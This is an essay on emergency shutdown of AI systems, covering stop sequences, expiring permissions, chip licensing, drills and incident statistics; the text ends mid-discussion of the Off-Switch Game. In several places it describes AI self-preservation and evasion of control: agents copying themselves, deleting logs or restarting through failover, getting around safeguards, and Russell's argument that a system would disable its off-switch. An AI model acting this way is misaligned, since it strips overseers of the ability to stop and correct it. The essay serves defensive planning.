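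Customers add their own failover, so a program that runs an agent may switch to another company's model when the first one stops answering. A hospital wants that continuity, but if the agent was doing harm, it may carry on with the new model. Closing the original model then won't stop the agent, so its developer has to get the customer or the outside services to revoke the agent's credentials.

A better stop for case A would run like this:

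1. While engineers are still verifying the alarm, operators switch off failover, automatic scaling and software updates in all three countries. They start copying logs to outside storage and warn the customers that will need a backup.
2. After the decision, the signed order goes to every region and to the cloud companies that offer the model.
3. Each of them closes its entrances to new requests, including the internal route.
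4. Agents start no new tasks. They have two minutes to complete or undo what they have begun.
5. Operators revoke the agents' credentials.
6. They set the required number of copies to zero in every scheduler, and the remaining copies end.
7. They isolate the machines from the network.
8. Staff send test requests to every entrance and check chip activity and power use, with readings that don't come from the region's own status page.

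If a region fails to acknowledge the order, its cloud provider can isolate it from outside while staff find out why.

Doing the steps in a different order would cause damage. If the copies are ended before automatic scaling is switched off, it will start replacements. Revoking credentials before agents have finished leaves bookings and payments half made, with no access to correct them. Isolating the network too early can block the stop order, and cutting power before saving the logs destroys evidence. The two-minute allowance lengthens the stop only slightly, from 61 minutes to about 63, and the preparation in step 1 adds no time because it happens during the half hour of verification.

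Operators need a second sequence for faster harm. If a thief is copying the weights, operators should cut the outbound connection at once and deal with unfinished bookings afterwards. Staff should decide beforehand which sequence to use for each kind of alarm, so that nobody has to work it out during the transfer.

### When an instant halt is dangerous

Perez distinguishes four paradigms of stopping, which help show which stopping sequence suits a given AI system. The simplest is the escalator, where an immediate stop is usually safe. Even so, Washington's transit system in the 1980s kept the abrupt stop for emergencies and used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, slowing the steps over a distance of up to 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) to keep riders from pitching forward. A chatbot that answers casual questions fits the escalator paradigm, because stopping it mid-sentence does little more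 than annoy the user.

A process plant needs an ordered shutdown. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting power. An AI system that runs equipment or moves money needs a controlled stop unless the harm is growing too fast to wait for it to finish.

On a railway, stopping one train affects the others. If a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides whether to continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked, but nobody had told them so. Customers of a stopped AI service could do something similarly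 rash, such as restarting their agents through another supplier, if all they see is an unexplained error. A short message saying that the stop is deliberate would help. (The House bill would have a company under an emergency order notify its users as far as practicable.)

Agentic AI, the fourth paradigm, combines these difficulties. The stop may have to follow a safe order, be verifiably genuine and reach several companies, all while the system acts to get around it. Every minute allowed for an orderly finish also gives a hostile agent time in which it can copy itself or destroy records. The two-minute allowance in case A makes sense for customers' agents that happen to run on the affected model, but an agent that is itself the danger shouldn't get it.

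A system can also become more dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013 a crew parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes to hold it. The air brakes helped hold the train, but only while a locomotive kept running. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Perez uses the accident to show why rules must cover the condition in which people leave a halted system. An AI agent that balances a power network or adjusts pumps at a water plant may also be keeping the network or plant stable, so before stopping the agent, operators need to know what will take over its work.

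### Work that is half finished

*Atomix*, a 2026 paper on agents' use of tools, gives the example of an agent booking a trip. The agent has placed a refundable hold on a flight, made a hotel reservation that costs a fee to cancel, and sent a confirmation email that nobody can take back. *Atomix* proposes a program that lets tools run when the agent calls them but delays the permanent effects until it is clear that the whole transaction can go through. The email would then wait until the flight and hotel were certain, so stopping the agent before then would leave much less to repair.

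Where a delay is impractical, developers can pair each step with a prepared remedy, such as cancelling the hotel room or refunding the payment. Programmers call such a chain of steps and remedies a saga. After a failure, the software applies the remedies in reverse order, according to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026). Developers still need these remedies if they return the agent to an earlier saved state, because doing so resets the agent's own records but leaves the hotel reservation in place, as *Mnemosyne* (2026) explains.

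The remedies also require access to the hotel's and airline's systems, so they are harder to carry out if operators have revoked every credential. One solution is to give a separate, conventional program credentials that allow cancellations and refunds but no new purchases. That program shouldn't depend on the stopped model to decide what to cancel, since operators may have stopped the model because of its faulty judgement.

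*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that when a step cannot be remedied, the user is owed a decision instead of a rollback. The paper rightly adds that an agent that stops correctly in the middle of a task has still failed the person who needed it done. Perez suggests that the law should require a delay before some actions become final, such as holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable, but only when the possible harm justifies the wait.

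When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing but barred new flights. An AI stop can likewise let transactions in progress finish while blocking new ones, as long as somebody sets in advance how long a transaction may run.

### Hospitals, banks and other dependants

A hospital that uses the model to sort incoming patients needs a substitute within minutes of a shutdown. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. This seems more realistic than demanding a full replacement, because a hospital can practise triage on paper for a day but can't keep an equally capable second AI system idle for years.

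Switching to another supplier's model is difficult when competitors have little spare capacity. Suppose the stopped developer handles 40 per cent of all requests in the market, and its competitors handle the other 60 per cent and can increase their volume by a tenth. They can take on another 6 points, or 15 per cent of the displaced requests. The rest will get errors, and unless the competitors have agreed on priorities, a hospital may queue behind an advertising agency. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, says in ITPro that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same few frontier models. If one of those models were stopped, the companies using it would all need a replacement on the same day.

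An earlier version of the same model is another possible backup. It is ready, customers' software already works with it, and the developer can run it on the same machines. But it may have the same fault, and switching to it achieves little if the weakness lies in the access service or in tools that both versions use.

If a group of criminals is misusing the model, the developer can suspend public access and keep a few verified customers, such as hospitals, connected. A shutdown for loss of control should not include these exemptions, because each one would leave copies of a dangerously behaving model running and give them somewhere to act.

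Good backups also make an early stop easier to justify. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects decision-makers to authorise drastic measures more readily when they know that society can manage the damage. In the fraudulent-payments example, if backups cut the cost of a wrongful stop from $2 million to $500,000, the threshold for stopping before review falls from 29 per cent to about 9 per cent.

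### Saving the evidence

Investigators and anyone trying to repair the damage need to know what the agents did. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queued work and taking snapshots of the sandboxes. It also recommends keeping tamper-evident logs, conversation histories, the documents an agent retrieved and the contents of its memory.

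A service running 1,000 copies of a model needs to keep only one verified set of weights, along with proof that the other copies matched it, because all the copies load the same weights. The service also needs to keep the record of each agent's work, which differs between agents but is much smaller than the weights. It should send these logs continuously to storage that agents can't alter, because an agent with enough access could otherwise delete them before anyone orders a stop.

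Saving evidence can delay a shutdown. A snapshot of a sandbox may take minutes, during which a hostile agent could continue to cause harm. Operators can usually avoid this problem by cutting off the sandbox's network access before taking the snapshot, which keeps the agent's memory intact while leaving it little ability to affect the outside world. If the agent is destroying data inside the isolated sandbox, operators should end the process and accept the loss of whatever was only in memory.

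### Conditions for a restart

Restarting can undo the stop, so Gruetzemacher recommends removing the threat before relaxing any of the measures that contain it. An adversarial system might have left dormant copies on other devices that could reactivate when the restrictions end. Accidental failures are easier to handle, and for those he favours circuit breakers that reset quickly, like the automatic halts on stock exchanges.

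The most basic condition for returning a system to service is evidence that somebody has found the cause and fixed it. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. Perez points out that the grounding order set no return date and required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly again. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in under three weeks, after the company trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated way around its safeguards. A filter against one known method is narrower evidence than a redesigned flight-control system, although the fault was also narrower.

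*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets stricter requirements for a model that proved more capable or more autonomous than its safeguards allowed for. If losses have occurred, the operator would have to audit everything the model did in that period, repair the harm and test the safeguards against the abilities the model has shown. It also proposes barring an AI system from safety-relevant actions while the means of shutting it down are not working. In case A, before any region reopens, the developer would have to add the forgotten data centre to its list and prove that a stop order now reaches it.

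Restarting a stopped service should not restore its old credentials. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running agents in sandboxes, invalidates the old credentials and issues new ones when a sandbox restarts, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. Deleting the sandbox also prevents a frozen agent from resuming.

Someone also has to review unfinished work before agents resume it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* cites research showing that an agent restored to an earlier state may produce a slightly different request when it retries. A bank that rejects only exact duplicates could then pay the same bill twice. For payments and other serious actions, staff should compare the agent's records with those of the outside service and decide which steps are still needed.

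Traffic returning after a stop can cause new failures. After Facebook's 2021 outage, its engineers worried that switching everything on at once would cause more crashes, partly because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden rise could have damaged electrical systems. An AI developer faces the same surge, made worse by customers' programs that have been retrying their requests since the stop.

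In case A, the developer could reopen one country to 1 per cent of its users, watch for at least as long as the original fault took to appear, and then raise the share in steps. Each country would need its own signed and numbered order to resume. Failover should stay off until all three countries are open, because otherwise a fault in the only working region would start the model in countries where nobody has cleared it to run.

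## Systems that stop unless permission is renewed

A stop order has no effect in a region it doesn't reach. An expiring permission avoids this problem because a server can stop without receiving a message. A signing service sends each server a signed authorisation to run the model for a short time. If the authorisation expires before a new one arrives, the server shuts down its copies of the model. To stop the model everywhere, the developer stops signing new authorisations.

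Expiring permissions would have helped in the failover example. The third country's data centre would have lost its permission along with the others, even if nobody had remembered it, and the extra copies couldn't have started without permission. The drawback is that the model also stops if the signing service breaks.

### How long the stop takes

Suppose a server loses contact with the signing service when its permission has time *R* left. Its clock may be slow by as much as *e*, and ending the copies takes time *h*. The time until it stops, *T*, is then at most

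*T ≤ R + e + h*

In the worst case, contact fails just after a renewal, so *R* is the full length of the permission. If a server renews a 60-second permission for inference every 20 seconds, between 40 and 60 seconds remain when contact fails. With a clock error of one second and five seconds to end the copies, the server stops within 66 seconds. With the same clock error and shutdown time, a chip with a 24-hour permission stops within 24 hours and six seconds.

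The bound also applies when the developer deliberately stops signing, but only if nobody can extend a permission. Like a stop order, each permission needs a fixed expiry time, not a countdown that begins on arrival. The signing service must not issue a stock of permissions in advance, and the operator must not be able to set the server's clock back.

In case A, an expiring permission is no faster than a stop order. Detection, verification and decision still take 55 minutes, and a delay of up to 66 seconds replaces about a minute of transmission and execution. The developer gains a limit that holds even in a region where the order fails to arrive. A 24-hour permission would expire far too late in some emergencies, since a thief with a 1-gigabit connection could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours.

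### The price in accidental outages

Short permissions let a brief fault shut down a service. During the 78-minute Claude outage of December 2025, copies of the model stayed loaded. If a similar routing fault had cut servers off from a signing service, 60-second permissions would have run out within the first minute, and the developer would have had to reload every copy afterwards. With 24-hour permissions renewed hourly, each server would have had at least 23 hours left when the fault began, and no copies would have stopped.

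Suppose the signing service fails for five minutes once a month, and reloading the model takes ten minutes. If permissions last 60 seconds, each failure interrupts service for about 14 minutes, which adds up to 2.8 hours a year. The same failures cause no interruption if permissions last 24 hours.

Backup signers help, but the developer has to decide how many signers must agree. The figures below assume three signers, each unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time (almost nine hours a year), independently of the others.

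| Signatures needed | Time without a valid signature, per year | Refusals needed to stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.03 seconds | Three |
| Two of three | about 95 seconds | Two |
| All three | about 26 hours | One |

Requiring two of three keys looks like the best compromise, although real failures are rarely independent. In 2021, for example, Facebook lost its main network and its backup together. If different countries hold the keys, the last column also depends on politics.

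False stops would do less damage if chips kept running at reduced capacity after a licence expired. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could do this, which might allow a hospital's most urgent requests to continue. Like the exemptions for verified customers, though, letting chips keep running would be unsafe if people lost control of an AI system.

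### Moving the check into the chip

A developer can rely on a software check only on machines it controls. In case C, a thief who has copied the weights can run them on software that omits the check. Researchers have therefore proposed building the check into the AI chip, which the thief needs and cannot easily alter.

The idea gained attention in Washington in 2024. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, writing for the Center for a New American Security, proposed using on-chip mechanisms to manage national security risks. A RAND study by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues looked for technical features that might let exporters sell some controlled chips more freely.

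Later work has focused on offline licensing, in which each licence lets a chip perform a set amount of computation. The chip needs no live connection, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that the licence could arrive on physical media. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that withholding a licence is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because the chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a stop signal.

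The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, who would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block guards something simple that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data. The design works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the logic it guards does not work.
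2. Each block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes the nonces to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with a secret key that never leaves its own premises.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key hard-wired into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
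5. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block halts its piece of logic until a new licence arrives.

An old licence doesn't work because it doesn't match the new nonce (a number used only once). Unplugging a chip also erases its allowance, so a chip stolen from a data centre would not work when plugged in elsewhere.

If a licence limits the number of operations a chip can perform, rather than how long it can run, nobody can extend the licence by setting back a clock. But a one-day licence then allows as many operations as the chip can perform in a day at full speed. An owner who ran the chip at a tenth of its speed could make the licence last ten days. That would be far too slow for training a large model but might be fast enough for running a single agent.

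Petrie estimates that 10,000 of the blocks would take up only about half a per cent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Signing the licences would be more demanding. One of his calculations assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day, which would require the authoriser to produce about 23,000 signatures a second. To keep chips running during network failures, he suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. Longer licences would also delay a stop, which could take three days if the licence lasted that long.

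That delay matters less for a long pause than for an emergency. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to halt frontier AI development worldwide, possibly for decades. Chip licences would suit such a halt well, because a delay of a few days at the start would make little difference.

### What tampering looks like

To use a chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of its security blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Attackers can edit circuits with a focused beam of ions, but Petrie notes that the features on advanced chips are smaller than most such tools can resolve. Attackers can also disturb the voltage or fire a laser at the chip to make it skip a check. Detectors in the blocks could respond by resetting the allowance to zero.

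A failed attack would therefore usually leave a chip that stops or miscalculates. A successful attack would be harder to notice, because the chip would no longer need licences. The authoriser would see only that requests had stopped, which also happens when a chip breaks or goes into storage, so someone would have to check in person.

Another layer of protection is a secure enclosure, a sealed casing with sensors that detect attempts to open it and can erase the keys inside. Banks already protect their most important cryptographic keys this way.

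Petrie mainly aims to stop a well-funded group from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation, and he treats resisting a state as a more ambitious goal. The cyber agent in case C might need far fewer chips. His estimates of how hard the blocks would be to defeat also need testing on real chips.

### Finding the chip

Location verification addresses a different problem, the smuggling of chips to countries where the US government does not allow them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

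Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret identity key and put it in a decoy computer near the server.

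Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait. This would matter if Singapore and Malaysia had given different orders.

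*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that an authority could withhold the next licence from a chip found in the wrong country. This works only if chips need licences to keep running, because knowing a chip's location does not stop it.

### What exists in December 2026

| Mechanism | Status | Can it stop computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' control of customer accounts | In use | Yes, on their own machines |
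| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring software | In use | No |
| Signed proof that a chip's configuration is genuine | In use on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips | No |
| Location checks based on delay | Demonstrated on H100 chips | No |
| Licensing through a chip's existing security hardware | Proposed | Yes |
| Embedded security blocks | Proposed | Yes |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposed | Yes |

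All the mechanisms that could stop a chip that someone else holds are still proposals. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking and usage restrictions in hardware their lowest rating for readiness, reserved for ideas without a working prototype. They rated controls that operators apply at the data centre, including chip kill switches, as highly ready. The H100 demonstration makes the lowest rating look too harsh for location tracking, but it still seems fair for usage restrictions.

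Fleet Intelligence is a program that customers install on their servers. NVIDIA says it reports each chip's condition and checks daily that nobody has altered its configuration. The company also says the software cannot modify how the chips operate. "There is no kill switch," it told Reuters, as quoted by the hardware site Wccftech.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make the program compulsory for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. If a smuggler removed the program, the chips would disappear from Nvidia's dashboard but keep working.

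### The Chip Security Act

US legislation has moved away from hardware controls as it has advanced. The Chip Security Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in May 2025, originally gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on covered chips, according to the Senate text. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a lighter version 42–0 in March 2026. That version did not require companies to add location tracking or remote disabling, ZDNet Korea reports in *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

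In June the bill's House sponsor proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Secretary a year to require a way of verifying whether exported chips have been illegally diverted. Companies might comply with on-site audits or signed inventories instead of tracking. The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch", or a location check that needs new hardware. It does not forbid a kill switch either, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

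By November the Senate's version of the defence bill also included the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include the act in the final version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the chip bills had changed little in the negotiations, so the limits on kill switches may well have survived. Congressional leaders had not yet published the final text, and Congress had not yet passed it.

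Other measures target access to chips. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines from successful smuggling cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These measures may reduce the number of chips whose holders are unknown, but they don't give anyone a way to stop a model already running on those chips.

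### Objections to chip licences

Installed chips don't have an off-switch, and designing and manufacturing new ones that do takes years. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had an off-switch from a certain date, older chips would provide half of the total computing power after ten months and an eighth after thirty. But the older chips would still exist, and they include the ones that run today's most capable models. Manufacturers that refused to take part would also keep producing chips without the switch.

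Anyone who stole the authoriser's key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to sign, keeping the keys in secure hardware, and using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were split into 100 batches, one stolen key would unlock 10,000 chips, which is still enough for a serious operation. The matching public key is hard-wired, so nobody could replace it in chips already sold.

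A rival state might prefer to destroy the keys, which would permanently disable every chip that depended on them. Backups in several countries reduce that risk but give thieves more places to steal the keys from. A state could also cut the connection to the authoriser and wait for the licences to run out. Longer licences protect against this but make stops slower, so a country worried about sabotage would choose longer licences than a country worried about runaway AI.

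Foreign buyers might also fear the government that issues the licences, since it could withhold them in a trade dispute as well as for safety reasons. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes one arrangement in which a licence from any one of several governments would be enough. This would prevent any single government from cutting off a buyer, but also from stopping a dangerous system on its own.

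Nvidia has long resisted tracking hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes the company as saying, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act, points to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

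The comparison is only partly fair. An off-switch does not need to read anyone's data, and Petrie's main design keeps no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract. Buyers could take apart a sample of chips to check for hidden functions. But someone else could still turn off the chips they bought, and a flaw in the blocks could disable chips that are authorized to run.

The last objection is that an expired chip licence stops harmless workloads along with dangerous ones. A hospital's triage system would stop along with a rogue agent on the same chip. Petrie leaves licences for particular models or approved tasks to future work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes requiring licences only for certain activities, such as very large training runs, and always allowing some basic set of safe actions.

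Limits on computation work better for training than for inference. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about 29 days and would be hard to mistake for anything else. Eight chips running a stolen model for a day would use less than three millionths of that computation. A limit low enough to restrict them would also restrict many ordinary businesses.

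## Finding out whether the stop will work

A developer can follow its shutdown plan exactly and still leave the AI system running in one region. Equipment or people may fail, or the system may interfere. Developers can test equipment and staff much as a refinery tests its emergency valves. Testing the AI system is harder, because it may behave differently in a drill than in an emergency.

### Fifty sites that nearly always stop

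Engineers rate an emergency control by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when somebody uses it. Suppose the developer in case A, the cooperative company with servers in three countries, runs its model at fifty sites, and a stop order works 99.9 per cent of the time at each one. If failures are independent, the chance that all fifty stop is 0.999 to the fiftieth power, or 95.1 per cent, so at least one site would keep running in about one emergency in twenty.

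The target suggested earlier for case A was a confirmed stop within 61 minutes in at least 95 of 100 emergencies. Site failures alone would account for nearly all the misses this target permits, leaving almost none for other causes, such as a manager sleeping through a phone call. For an order to stop all fifty sites 99.9 per cent of the time, each site could fail only about once in 50,000 orders.

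Adding a backup control at each site is usually cheaper than perfecting the existing one. Suppose the job scheduler and the remote power control each fail on 1 per cent of orders. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 per cent of orders, or one in 10,000. If instead a tenth of each control's failures come from a cause that disables both, that cause alone accounts for 0.1 per cent of orders. The remaining failures coincide on about 0.008 per cent (0.9 per cent squared), so both controls fail on about 0.11 per cent of orders, about eleven times the rate for independent controls.

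Adding a third control with the same weakness would lower the total only to 0.10 per cent, while halving the failures from shared causes would lower it to 0.06 per cent. These causes are often mundane, such as an expired certificate or a software update that breaks both controls on the same night. Facebook's 2021 outage, when the main and backup networks went down together, was a failure of this sort.

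Some shared causes of failure can be made harmless. A broken connection would block every stop order sent over it, but it would also block the renewal of the site's permission to run, so the site would still stop when that permission expired. According to Perez, many process plants use the same principle, with equipment that moves towards its safe state if power or a signal is lost.

### What a drill can prove

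An emergency control is rarely used, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for months. Suppose a control develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. If staff test it once a year and repair any faults they find, it will be out of order about 5 per cent of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to about 0.4 per cent. If nobody tests it, it has a 39 per cent chance of being broken after five years.

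Hidden faults probably appear much more often in an AI service, because engineers keep changing the software and adding data centres. If one appeared each year on average, a control tested annually would be broken 37 per cent of the time.

An untested switch may work perfectly, but its owner has no basis for quoting a failure rate, and a few successful drills don't reveal much. After 20 drills without a failure, the switch could still fail as often as 14 per cent of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing at the same confidence level that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time would take 299 successes in a row.

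No developer will shut down its whole service 299 times, but one could stop each of its fifty sites once a month, which gives 600 tests a year. If all 600 succeed and the sites are alike, the failure rate per site is probably below 0.5 per cent. But if each site failed to stop 0.5 per cent of the time, all fifty would stop in only 78 per cent of emergencies, so a year without a failed test wouldn't establish the 95.1 per cent in the example.

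Stopping one site at a time also misses faults that appear only when every site stops together. Netflix built a program that switches off its own servers at random to check that the service keeps running. A stop drill has to confirm that the service goes down, and the failover that lets a company pass the Netflix test could prevent that by moving work to other servers. So a developer also needs to run an occasional full drill, at a quiet hour and after warning hospitals and others that depend on the service.

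Staff shouldn't get the same warning. All three of OpenAI's alarms last summer came on weekends, so some drills should start on a Saturday night. The drills should use the real keys and carry on until the service is running again, since a restart can fail too. The organisers could also leave ten copies of the model running and see how many the staff find.

Written plans are no substitute for a drill. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, as Perez describes it, calls for developers to state how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint. Without a drill, developers can only guess how long it would take.

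### Confirming that it has stopped

The EU AI Act sets out whom companies and authorities must notify about a dangerous system, but Perez finds that none of these duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. This is a serious gap, because checking can reveal that a stop partly failed while there is still time to complete it.

Suppose staff check all fifty sites, miss 5 per cent of those still running, and can stop any they find. The chance that a given site keeps running unnoticed falls from 0.1 to 0.005 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the fifty does falls from one in 20 to one in 400.

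One way to check is attestation, or signed evidence from the hardware. As with chip licences, staff send a machine a fresh random number, and a security chip signs it together with a fingerprint of the software the machine has loaded. Nvidia's latest chips can already prove that their configuration is genuine, but proving that no copy of a model is running would take more. A machine that doesn't reply may be off, or it may still be running with a broken connection.

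Power use is harder to fake. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts under full load and roughly a tenth of that when idle. When 10,000 of them go idle, the building's demand falls from about 7 megawatts to 0.7, which any meter will show. But a single surviving copy on eight chips would draw only 5.6 kilowatts, less than 1 per cent of the idle load. To find it, the operator would need a meter on each server, and even then couldn't tell from the readings whether a server was running that copy or another customer's work.

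All of this depends on knowing which sites to check. In the failover example, someone had left a new data centre off the list for stop orders. If staff use the same list to confirm the stop, they will miss it again. Invoices from cloud companies are a better starting point, because somebody is usually paying for every chip in use.

### Fourteen hundred incidents

Reliable controls don't help if nobody uses them. The most extensive evidence on this comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez set aside 80 to develop his categories and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the rest from the same news reports. The models recorded what stopped each system and, if nothing did, whether anything could have. Perez fixed the rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the whole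 collection.

He dropped 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. Of the remaining 1,213, 972 (80 per cent) had no stop and 241 did. Companies withdrew the system themselves in 76 of those 241, agencies ordered the stop in 58, courts ordered it in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system, which is what most people picture when they hear "kill switch", accounted for only 32.

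Of the 972 incidents in which no stop was used, 340 had one available. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 lacked the technology. For agentic systems, by contrast, technology was what was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

In the study, a stop was available in about 580 incidents, and somebody used it in 238 of them, or 41 per cent. The comparison with the fifty sites is rough, but even if 41 per cent is much too low, people and institutions look far less reliable than equipment that works 99.9 per cent of the time.

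It is probably too low. The two models' labels differed most on whether a stop was "available" or merely "possible", and Perez's rules counted many of the disputed cases as "available". Stops that quietly prevented harm are also less likely to reach the database. Many of the harms were over before anyone could have intervened. For example, a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry counts as an incident without a stop, though no official with a shutdown order could have reached the car in time.

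The finding that legal authority was usually missing depends partly on how Perez defined a legal gap. One rule counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, and Claude cited it in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is detecting such content would classify many of those cases as technical. Relying on two language models is also a problem because they can make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five.

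Perez counts only two incidents in the database in which a system resisted a stop: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept raising a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither looks much like a machine defending itself. But only a tenth of the incidents involved agentic systems, so we can't tell from the database how more capable agents will behave.

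### Six ways a stop fails

Perez also describes six scenarios in which a stop fails. For each one, the last column below adds a question that could be used in a drill or review.

| Scenario | Why the stop fails | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations | It acts too fast, and completed trades are hard to unwind | How much can it sell before a stop takes effect? |
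| An agent lets a connected oven overheat, and only a child is at home | The person on the spot has no account and no button | Can someone without a login stop it? |
| An agent diverts power to its own computing and shuts down a country's desalination plants | Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants | How long does recovery take, and what will people drink meanwhile? |
| A system gets around the safeguards on a model's dangerous knowledge and uses it to cause a catastrophe | Evidence may be scarce, and the system may resist | Can the system alter the records that would justify a stop? |
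| An assistant drifts beyond its task through a series of reasonable steps | No single step seems to warrant a stop | Does anyone look at the steps together? |
| A pilot continues an unstable landing approach that the rules say to abandon | The pilot doesn't decide to stop | Do people use the control in an unannounced drill? |

In September 2026 a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity with no AI involved, so the desalination scenario is more plausible than it sounds. Drift may be the easiest of the six to detect. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95 per cent of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened.

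The pilots' record is the most worrying for kill switch designers, because pilots have training, clear rules and a working control, yet abandon only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Practice and reminders may help. After the fatal escalator accident in Somerville, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The response was much faster with the same button, but this is only one case.

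### Would the system let people stop it?

An AI system may not stay passive when someone tries to switch it off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation of why. A machine with the objective of fetching coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. If it is intelligent enough to work this out, disabling the off-switch becomes a step towards fetching the coffee. The argument assumes only that the system chooses whichever action best serves its objective, not that it has a survival instinct.

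*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) showed that uncertainty can reverse this incentive. In the game, a robot is considering an action without knowing whether it would be good for the person the robot serves. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person veto it by switching the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

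| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
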